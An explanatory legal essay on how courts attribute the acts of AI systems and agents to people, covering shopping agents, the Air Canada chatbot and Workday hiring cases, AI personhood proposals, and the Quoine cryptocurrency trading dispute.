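# How courts decide whether humans control an AI system, and what follows for AI agents

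## What courts are asked about AI and human control

When an AI system buys something, publishes a false statement, turns down a loan application or designs a machine part, a court may have to decide whether a person did it, and if so, which person. Lawyers call this attribution, which means treating an act or statement as that of a particular legal person. A legal person is a human being or a body, such as a company, that can hold rights and bear liability. Attribution is easy with ordinary tools. If someone types a letter, the letter is theirs, not the keyboard maker's.

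AI makes it harder to attribute a result to a person, for two reasons. First, developers train an AI model instead of writing out its rules, and they cannot list in advance everything it will do. A deterministic program, by contrast, always gives the same output for the same input, and its behaviour can be traced to rules its programmers fixed beforehand. Second, several people contribute to each result: the developer, who builds the model or the product around it; the deployer, a business or public body that uses the system in its own activity; and the user, who gives it the task. Courts have often tried to choose among them by asking who controlled the system, but they have not always meant the same thing by control.

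The newest disputes concern AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as browsing, buying or running code.

### The parts of a shopping agent

One example is Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant, which is the subject of a lawsuit Amazon brought against Perplexity. If a user asks the assistant to buy a laptop charger, it will search for chargers, compare them and order one.

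Perplexity's system has three parts, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity. The browser and the assistant inside it run on the user's computer, while the AI model that works out what to do next runs on Perplexity's servers. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, draws on the appeal court's opinion to describe how these parts work together. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction about where to go next on the site. The user's computer carries out the instruction, the shop's website returns a new page, and the process repeats.

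Only the browser exchanges data with the shop. When the user first logs in, the shop sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters unique to that user. The browser returns the cookie on later visits so that the shop recognises the account. A page request triggered by the assistant therefore carries the same cookie as one the user makes by hand. According to EFF, the password stays on the user's device.

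OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so websites interact with OpenAI's machines rather than the user's. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that agents in general are moving that way. A legal test that depends on where the software runs may therefore soon be outdated.

Each part can leave a record. The user's device holds the browsing history. The developer's servers receive the request and the screenshots, which the developer may or may not keep. The website has its own log of the pages it served. How much these records reveal varies a lot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents from public information, without testing them. Ten give a detailed trace of the agent's actions and visible reasoning, and six give a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offer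 no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hits a usage limit. The website's log may not show whether a visitor was an agent or a person, because six of the products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a site can verify their origin. A court that wants to know who picked the charger may depend on logs that one of the parties owns, if they exist.

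### Four levels of steering

Steering covers the instructions, approvals and corrections that a person gives an agent before and during its work. Autonomy, its counterpart, is the degree to which a system chooses its own actions without a person specifying or approving them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels, based on whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For legal purposes, it is more useful to ask exactly what the person agreed to, and four levels of steering are enough for that.

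Under step approval, the agent proposes each click or command and waits for approval. Some coding agents do this for sensitive operations such as editing files. In principle, this is the closest supervision of the four. Yet users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and Anthropic suggests that the review can become a habit. The company has since made a more autonomous mode the default on several plans. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it concedes that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure does not prove carelessness. It does mean that a log of 200 approvals is weak evidence that anyone thought about any particular one.

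In plan approval, the agent sets out what it intends to do, the user approves or changes the whole plan at once, and the agent carries it out. For a purchase, the plan can be a full shopping cart. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases by agents, uses a signed digital record called the "Cart Mandate" to capture the user's final authorisation of a specific cart, down to the exact items.

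When a user gives an agent only a goal, such as finding a charger that fits the laptop and costs under $30, the agent picks the brand, the seller and the delivery date. Comet works roughly this way, and Staufer and colleagues found that it gives users no way to be involved while a task runs. Other products add an approval step at the end. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout, so the user in effect gives only a goal for the search and then approves the result.

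People steer an agent least when they give it a standing instruction and nobody watches it work. For example, an office manager tells an agent to order more chargers whenever the cupboard holds fewer than five, and then forgets about it. In six of the 30 products in the index, an event such as a new email or a change in a database can set off an agent with no human involvement in the task itself. AP2 also has a separate record for purchases of this kind, the "Intent Mandate", which authorises the agent to buy within limits the user set earlier, without the user having seen the specific purchase.

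The same product can operate at several of these levels in one afternoon, so a court learns little from its name. Published autonomy scores do not settle much either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, includes the statement that fully autonomous agents are "not yet in operation", but Staufer and colleagues place Comet at levels 4 to 5 on a scale whose top level is full autonomy. A judge will do better to ask who could have stopped the purchase, and when.

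Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent will still run at low autonomy if its developer makes it ask before each action. If a user had no way to intervene, that is usually because the developer did not build one. This matters for attribution because an agent that its user cannot control can still be under someone else's control.

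### Why courts ask

Courts are most often asked about control when they must decide who pays for a loss. If an AI agent orders 300 chargers instead of three, or buys one that sets fire to a kitchen, several legal rules could decide who pays. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, shows that control plays a different part in each. Negligence makes people pay for harm that they failed to take reasonable care to avoid. It depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected that kind of harm, and control means having been able to prevent it. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's conduct, as a firm does for its electrician's faulty wiring, and control means the power to direct how the other works. Under product liability, a manufacturer answers for defects that arose while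 the product was under its control. Strict liability, which usually applies to dangerous activities, makes the responsible party pay however careful it was, so control matters little.

Interface proposes that liability should move from users to developers as an agent's autonomy rises. The main objection, which the brief includes, is that users who expect to avoid liability may deploy very autonomous agents without much thought. Interface would therefore leave users some duty even at the highest level of autonomy, at least in choosing the agent and deciding to use it.

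A court may instead have to decide who the author or inventor is. Copyright and patents generally go to whoever made or conceived the thing, so the court asks how much of it came from a human. A user billed for 300 chargers that her AI agent ordered wants to show that she barely steered the agent, but if she applies for copyright in a picture that an AI system produced, she has the opposite incentive.

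In other cases the issue is whether a protective rule applies at all. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The restriction does not apply if an employee really took part in the decision. If a lender rejects a loan application, it will point to the employee who signed the decision, and the applicant will try to prove that the signature was a formality. Human review counts only if the person checks the automated decision and has the power and information to change it.

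Finally, courts ask about control to settle whose speech or property something is. If a shop's chatbot promises a discount, a court may have to decide whether the shop made that promise. Similar questions arise about who owns what a system produces, and who counts as the visitor when an agent enters a website's servers against the owner's wishes.

### What a ruling settles

A judgment contains several kinds of statement, and some apply more widely than others. A finding of fact is a court's decision about what happened or how a system works, for example, that an agent's page requests pass through the user's own computer. That finding applies to the version of the product in the case and rests on the evidence those parties produced. A court would need separate evidence to find the same about a rival's agent, and might need it for the same agent after an update.

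A ruling on what a statute means applies more widely. In Amazon's case, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. Cooley reports that the judges read "whoever" to mean a person, not a software tool. That reading applies regardless of who made the software, but it is specific to the statute and doesn't determine who counts as an "author" in copyright law.

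A court's assumptions carry over least to other cases, though readers easily mistake them for rulings. A judge who writes that the claimant would lose even if the software were an agent in the legal sense has not decided whether it is one. Courts also make assumptions without stating them. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company that reached Facebook users' data with the users' permission. The Ninth Circuit later said, in a passage Wu quotes, that it had "assumed without discussion" in that case that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. Ten years after the decision, the trial judge in Amazon's case relied on *Power Ventures*, but the appeal judges treated who had done the accessing as an open question.

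The stage of the case also matters because the findings in a preliminary injunction are provisional. A court issues this kind of order before trial, based on an estimate of who is likely to win. Amazon's case has produced two interim decisions. The trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit lifted the bar in August. Cooley stresses that even the second decision is an assessment of likely success on the current record. The Ninth Circuit's reading of "whoever" will probably survive a trial because it does not rest on evidence, but its conclusion about Comet might not if the evidence changes.

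A final appellate judgment carries the most weight. It ends the dispute between the parties, and in common-law countries such as the United States and England, the courts below the one that issued it must follow its ruling on the law. Judges elsewhere may find its reasoning persuasive but are free to reject it. Appeal courts usually accept the trial court's facts unless they are plainly wrong, so a final judgment can rest on an outdated description of the technology and still bind lower courts on the law.

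Regulators' letters are narrower. An agency explains how it will apply its rules to one company's question, on facts the company supplied. That may be all the company needs to go ahead, but the agency can change its position, and a court can disagree with it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, US federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Non-binding guidance, which agencies publish for everybody, has even less formal force, and departing from it is not in itself illegal. But officials who process applications tend to follow it, and Interface notes that courts in negligence cases look to policymakers' guidance when deciding what reasonable care required.

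Across these different kinds of ruling, "control" has had eight main meanings:

- Some courts have asked about legal status: whether software can be an actor in law at all, or only the tool of someone who is.
- Others have looked to predictability, and have traced a program's acts to the people who fixed its rules in advance.
- In disputes over websites, control has meant direction by a user, who chose the task and told the agent to carry it out.
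- Where a system has made a false statement or a promise, judges have looked at control of the design, and at the company that built the system or put it before the public.
- For copyright and patents, what counts is a human being's creative contribution to the result.
- Under rules on automated decisions, control means human review by someone who could have decided otherwise.
- On the road it means the duties of a driver, which can fall on a person who is not touching the wheel.
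- Control can also mean the power to change or stop a system, whether or not anyone used it.

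## Tool, agent or person: the legal status of AI software

Courts have had little difficulty deciding that software is not a legal person. The Ninth Circuit, for example, treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool and not a person. This does not establish that a human controlled what the software did, because "software is not a person", "software is a tool" and "a human controlled what it did" are separate claims. A dog is not a person, and the law may treat it as its owner's instrument, but the owner does not choose whom it bites. Conversely, a company is a legal person even though humans make its decisions.

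Written out, the tempting argument runs like this:

1. Only legal persons can bear liability.
2. Software is not a legal person.
3. So whatever the software did is the act of some person.
4. So a person controlled what it did.

Both premises are correct under current law, but they do not show that the act is legally attributable to anyone. The law often leaves a loss with whoever suffered it, as when lightning burns down a barn. A court in Hangzhou, China, held that an AI model was not a legal person, but it did not hold the developer to a promise the model had generated. Concluding that some person is responsible because the software is not requires a further rule that somebody must be responsible.

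According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law prevents defendants from using a lack of human control as an excuse, without declaring that humans control these systems. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

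The final step, from "some person's act" to "a person controlled it", fails because people are liable for many things they do not control. A delivery firm pays for the harm its driver causes by running a red light against orders, and a tiger's keeper pays for the harm the tiger causes, however strong the cage was. A judgment against a company is therefore poor evidence that anyone there controlled the software. This matters most under rules where the test is control. A lender can be liable for what its scoring program did and still be unable to show that an employee reviewed the decision.

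### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known example of a company being held responsible for its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer was wrong, and it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the refund within a week. The airline refused it, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

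The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Rivers found all of these. Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

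Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. Rivers concluded that the airline was "in effect" suggesting the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Later summaries, including Frankfurt Kurnit's, report that the airline itself argued its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", which the decision does not quite support.

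Rivers attributed the chatbot's statement to Air Canada without finding out how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave him no information about it, and many chatbots only match keywords to templates, as Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. He did not ask whether anyone had written the sentence or could have predicted it. He faulted the airline for a lack of care over its website, without finding that anyone there controlled the statement.

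### Why a program cannot be an agent in law

Air Canada described its chatbot as one of its agents, but "agent" has a narrower meaning in law than in computing. The usual reference in US law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it, though it is not legislation. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Under this definition, both the principal and the agent must be persons.

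Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* recounts that the Restatement's drafters said software can be neither principal nor agent. They classed programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", alongside animals and inanimate objects. Kleinberger's agency-law textbook (2011) applies this even to a program that serves as an intermediary between two parties. Desai and Riedl add a practical reason not to treat software as an agent. Agency law controls human agents partly by threatening them with lost pay, damages or prosecution, and software has no stake in any of these.

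But the drafters qualified their view by describing programs as instrumentalities "at present". Powell argues that they had only simple automated programs in mind, because the article they relied on describes a machine that merely responds to its internal programming and outside inputs. Systems that handle situations their makers did not anticipate might deserve a different answer. This is a fair criticism of the supporting argument, but the main obstacle remains because an AI agent that plans well still has no legal capacity to consent, own money or be sued.

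Users can be worse off if the law treats AI software as a tool rather than an agent. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant who is told only to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and picks a $150 courier over $75 post. The employer has to cover the cost if the assistant reasonably believed that the instruction allowed it. But a principal can sometimes escape a deal that the agent had no authority to make, provided the principal did nothing to make the seller think the agent had that authority. If software is only a tool, there is no agent whose authority a court can examine, and the purchase looks like the user's own. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to borrow concepts from agency law anyway, for instance by treating a user's settings and permission toggles as evidence of what the user authorised.

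The Restatement also leaves open whose instrument a program is. The user, the deployer and the developer can all be said to use the same system, and the largest US case on AI hiring tools depends on which of them used it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screen applicants through software from Workday, and that he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not cover it.

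Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Hiring is such a function, and Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. The agent here is Workday, a company that can consent and be sued, so the ruling fits the Restatement's view that a program cannot be an agent.

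Lin explained that a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the program to sort people by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of a company whose email service delivers the rejections.

Workday also wanted Lin to distinguish software from human decision-makers, but she found nothing in the statutes to support this. Earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not at how the delegate performed it. In one of those cases, a benefits administrator had used mortality tables that led to lower pensions for women. On Workday's reasoning, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically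 Black colleges without employers knowing. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin reasoned that, without agent liability, it seemed nobody would be liable.

In 1993 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable as their employers' agents, partly because employers control their staff closely and will correct them. Lin answered that nobody had alleged that Workday and its tools were "under the tight control of its customers". So the customers' weak control counted in favour of holding the vendor liable. This part of Lin's ruling makes little sense if a person must always have controlled the software.

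All of this rests on Mobley's allegations, which a judge has to accept as true at that stage. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let the claims of disparate impact go ahead, meaning claims that a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others, whatever anyone intended.

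In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants over forty to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she ruled on claims under California's own employment law, holding that under this law Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct, whether or not the employers are liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, quote her description of the actor as "Workday, through its algorithmic decision-making tools". This wording treats the software as a tool of the vendor, not of the employers who subscribed to it.

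Workday disputes that. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says that each customer switches on and configures the features and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a challenged feature as from the 112 that had. If the evidence bears this out, it would undercut the claim that employers delegated hiring to Workday. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet found that the software rejected anyone.

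### Proposals to make AI a person

Lawmakers could change software's legal status, and the law already treats companies as persons though they aren't human. The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Someone injured by such a robot could then claim against the robot's own fund or insurance without first working out whether the programmer, the owner or the operator was at fault.

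In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They argued, among other things, that companies are a bad model because humans represent and direct a company. Another common objection is that a robot has only the assets somebody gives it, so an underfunded electronic person would mostly protect its maker from liability. The law could also impose the proposed fund and insurance directly on the maker, without creating a new legal person. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and in 2020 Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

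Others have looked to company law for a way to give AI software legal status. Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern that uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of US business entity. A founder sets up an LLC, binds it by its operating agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves, so that the company has no members. The LLC is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but no human directs it. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this, and Powell concedes that state legislatures could prevent it by amending their LLC statutes.

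Powell argues that personhood should follow from autonomy, and so favours recognising autonomous systems directly, with the shell company as a fallback. Goldstein and Salib's *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025), which Desai and Riedl cite as an opposing view, goes further and argues that the law should treat artificial general intelligence as it treats humans.

Several US states have instead ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies, including courts, from recognising AI as a person. These laws exclude electronic persons, but it is less clear how they apply to Bayern's shell, because the legal person there is an LLC. The laws also do not determine who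 pays when software causes harm.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias also linked responsibility to control but drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition, as does an operator who has been told how it behaves, but this is not true of machines that learn. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. A system that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) may go on learning after it is sold, so making mistakes is part of how it works. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such a machine because nobody can predict what it will do. Society must either give up these machines, which he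 thought unrealistic, or live with a gap in responsibility.

Daniel Tigard disputes this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as attributing an act to a person, asking for reasons and demanding amends, and that these are flexible enough to apply to new technology. The reply can be more direct for legal liability, because strict and vicarious liability never depended on predicting the particular act. Air Canada had to pay although there was no evidence that its staff could have foreseen what its chatbot said.

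Matthias's worry has more force where the law asks what someone intended, as it did in Mobley's case. A biased program can reject applicants without anyone intending it. Disparate-impact claims cover such cases because they don't require proof of intent, but their future is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop using the theory in civil-rights enforcement. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that the federal age law gives job applicants no such claim, and two federal appeal courts agree. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let the company appeal the point to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. If Workday eventually wins on this point there, older applicants screened out unintentionally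 by a program would have no claim under that law.

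## Predictability: programs that do only what they were written to do

Long before machine learning, courts treated a program's acts as the acts of the people who told it what to do, because it could do nothing else. One of the best-known statements of this idea is in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a car insurance case decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit.

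Alfred Bockhorst's State Farm car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid his premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4 he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent sent the cheque on without mentioning the accident or the time the payment arrived. State Farm's computer, which had no record of either, reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident. Claims staff had known about the accident since October 6, but the company waited until November to tell Bockhorst he was not covered.

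Under Kansas law, State Farm lost its right to refuse cover only if it gave up that right intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. It argued that nobody had intended anything, because the reinstatement resulted from "the inexorable processes of a computer". The judges disagreed, writing that a computer follows the information and directions people supply. "If the computer does not think like a man," they wrote, "it is man's fault." State Farm had to honour the policy.

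That sentence is broader than the case required. State Farm conceded that the cheque would never have gone into the computer if its agent had mentioned the accident, and several employees knew the facts before the notice went out. The judges held the company responsible for what its staff knew and failed to do. They did not ask what the programmers had been thinking, so the decision gives little guidance for cases where no employee knew anything until the deal was done.

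### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned cryptocurrency trades made one night while no human was watching.

Quoine ran a trading platform and was also its main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set those offers. B2C2, an English firm, traded on the platform with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost single-handedly.

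Boonen's program read the 20 best orders on the platform and passed them through a chain of strategies, each of which adjusted the price from the one before. If there were no usable orders, the first strategy could not run and the rest would fail. Boonen therefore programmed in an invented fallback price, known as a "deep price". For sales of ether, he started with a very high number of bitcoin per ether, cut it to 50 and settled on 10. The market rate at the time of the dispute was around 0.04.

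On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders. The setting that should have raised an alert was off. Over the next six days traders used up the existing orders, and by April 19 few were left. The platform used those orders to calculate its customers' collateral, and it classified two customers who had borrowed ether, the firm Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, as no longer able to cover their loans. It automatically placed orders to buy ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was Boonen's fallback price once the cheaper offers ran out.

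The platform completed 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 handed over about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,093 bitcoin. The platform did not check whether the buyers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had 13.5.

At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made a filled order "irreversible".

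Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which applies when one side to a contract is mistaken and the other side knows it. In Singapore, such a contract is void if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of it. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. Both rules require the court to examine somebody's knowledge, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

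### Why the court examined the programmer

Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. They first had to decide whether the programs had made contracts. They drew on an English case about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurer in that case was bound by policies it did not yet know about, because it had chosen to do business that way. The traders on Quoine's platform had also chosen to let their programs deal with each other, so their ignorance of the trades did not prevent a contract.

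The finding that the programs were deterministic helped the court decide whose knowledge counted. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, saw no point in asking what the traders knew, since they took no part in the individual trades. Because the programs were deterministic, he reasoned, a court could trace an output back to the person who wrote the rule behind it and ask why that person wrote it. His test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer meant to take advantage of that.

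Academic critics of the trial judgment had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not happened yet. Menon answered that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, not the particular accident. He also extended the period in which knowledge counts to run from the writing of the program to the moment of the contract, including what the person running the program learns in between. If Boonen had noticed on April 18 that a fault was emptying the order book and left his software on in order to profit, his knowledge would have counted. The email of April 20 did not count because it came after the trades.

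The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered how one might happen. The judge called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to overturn these findings.

The test of the programmer's knowledge is well known, but the majority did not need it to reject the claim that the contracts were void. They held that the buyers had made no mistake about a term of the contract, because the price was exactly what the two programs had produced. The buyers' mistake was to assume that the platform would work properly. The judges examined Boonen's knowledge on the assumption that this mistake had been about a term. His knowledge mattered more to the claim in equity, because the judges left open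 whether equity can help someone whose mistake is not about a term.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the buyers were not mistaken about a term of the contract, but he thought the mistake was fundamental enough for a court to intervene in equity.

Mance objected that the majority's test was nearly impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, or to believe that every conceivable trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. When people negotiate in person, a court considers the state of the market to decide whether one side must have noticed the other's mistake. Looking only at what the programmer thought months earlier ignores the market on the night of the trades. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", proposed asking what any reasonable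 trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2's email showed that the company had recognised a major error as soon as it looked.

The majority called a similar argument from Quoine "wholly artificial", because the parties had agreed to trade without a last look and had not bargained for a right to review the result. Mance replied that the law helps people who are subject to misrepresentation or duress even if they could have protected themselves by contract and did not. He also thought Quoine's carelessness should not decide the matter, since a mouse eating through a cable could have caused the same breakdown.

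Mance's test is easier to apply than the majority's because market prices are easier to prove than a programmer's past thoughts. But it makes completed trades less secure. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance would have protected innocent later buyers, and he noted that nobody had raised these sales as an obstacle to reversing the trades. A trader in B2C2's position could still find itself short of bitcoin that it had sold overnight in good faith.

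### What the ruling leaves open for systems that learn

The Singapore Court of Appeal framed its test only for deterministic programs. The trial judge, in a passage Mance quoted, expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test does not depend on how the software works, so a court could apply it unchanged to a learning system.

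The majority's test is harder to apply to AI systems, even when their output isn't random. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software around it usually picks among them with some randomness. A developer can switch the randomness off, and the model will then, in principle, always give the same answer to the same input. It would fit the court's definition of a deterministic program, but nobody could trace its answer back to a rule that a person wrote. With B2C2's program, a lawyer could ask Boonen why he chose 10 because he had typed in the number. Menon's reasoning also relied on the program being unable to develop its own responses to new conditions.

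Most AI agents also contain hand-written rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved shops. The majority's approach suits these rules well. If a developer gives an office-supplies agent a limit of $10,000 per item, a court can ask why the developer chose that limit, even if nobody can explain how the model chose the item.

### Statutes that do not ask about predictability

Legislators had already made automated contracts binding without examining anyone's state of mind. In the United States the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them at each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or saw the terms. An electronic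 record binds a person if it was that person's act, which the other side can prove in any way. The official commentary treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own.

Despite the name, UETA treats an electronic agent as a tool. According to the commentary, whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters acknowledged their assumption that these programs stay within their preset programming. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn from experience, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to include them. So the drafters made the same assumption about computers as the judges in Bockhorst's case, but did not make it a condition of the rule.

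The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), passed in 2000, is narrower. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not explain when an action is attributable, so courts must look to other law, usually state law.

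The most recent text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024. It is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it is meant to cover AI systems as well as simpler programs. The parties can agree on how to attribute what a system does. If they have not, the Model Law attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. Predictability matters only after attribution, in deciding whether the other party may rely on the action. The other party may not rely on it if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

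This comes close to Mance's solution, since the question is what the other side would have realised, not what a programmer once thought. It doesn't fully solve the problem of two programs dealing with each other at night, because a court still has to decide what someone who was not watching "should have known", and whether a seller who learns of the error only the next morning may keep the money.

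### Two definitions of autonomy

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how English private law deals with harm caused by AI. The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists three features of this autonomy: an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output.

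Each of these marks removes something the majority in Singapore relied on. If the output does not follow predictably from the input, a court cannot easily work backwards from a bad result. Boonen could explain in court why his program settled on a price, but the developer of an opaque system cannot. Limited user control also weakens the argument that the traders had agreed to accept whatever their programs did within programmed parameters, because it is much less clear what a user has accepted when nobody can say what the parameters are.

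The 2026 statement is not law, although courts do take notice of the Taskforce's work, and the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed its 2019 statement on cryptoassets. More importantly for automated purchases, Whittaker notes that the 2026 statement excludes the formation of contracts by AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement mostly concerns claims for compensation, and the Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable unless the system's acts were of an unforeseeable kind.

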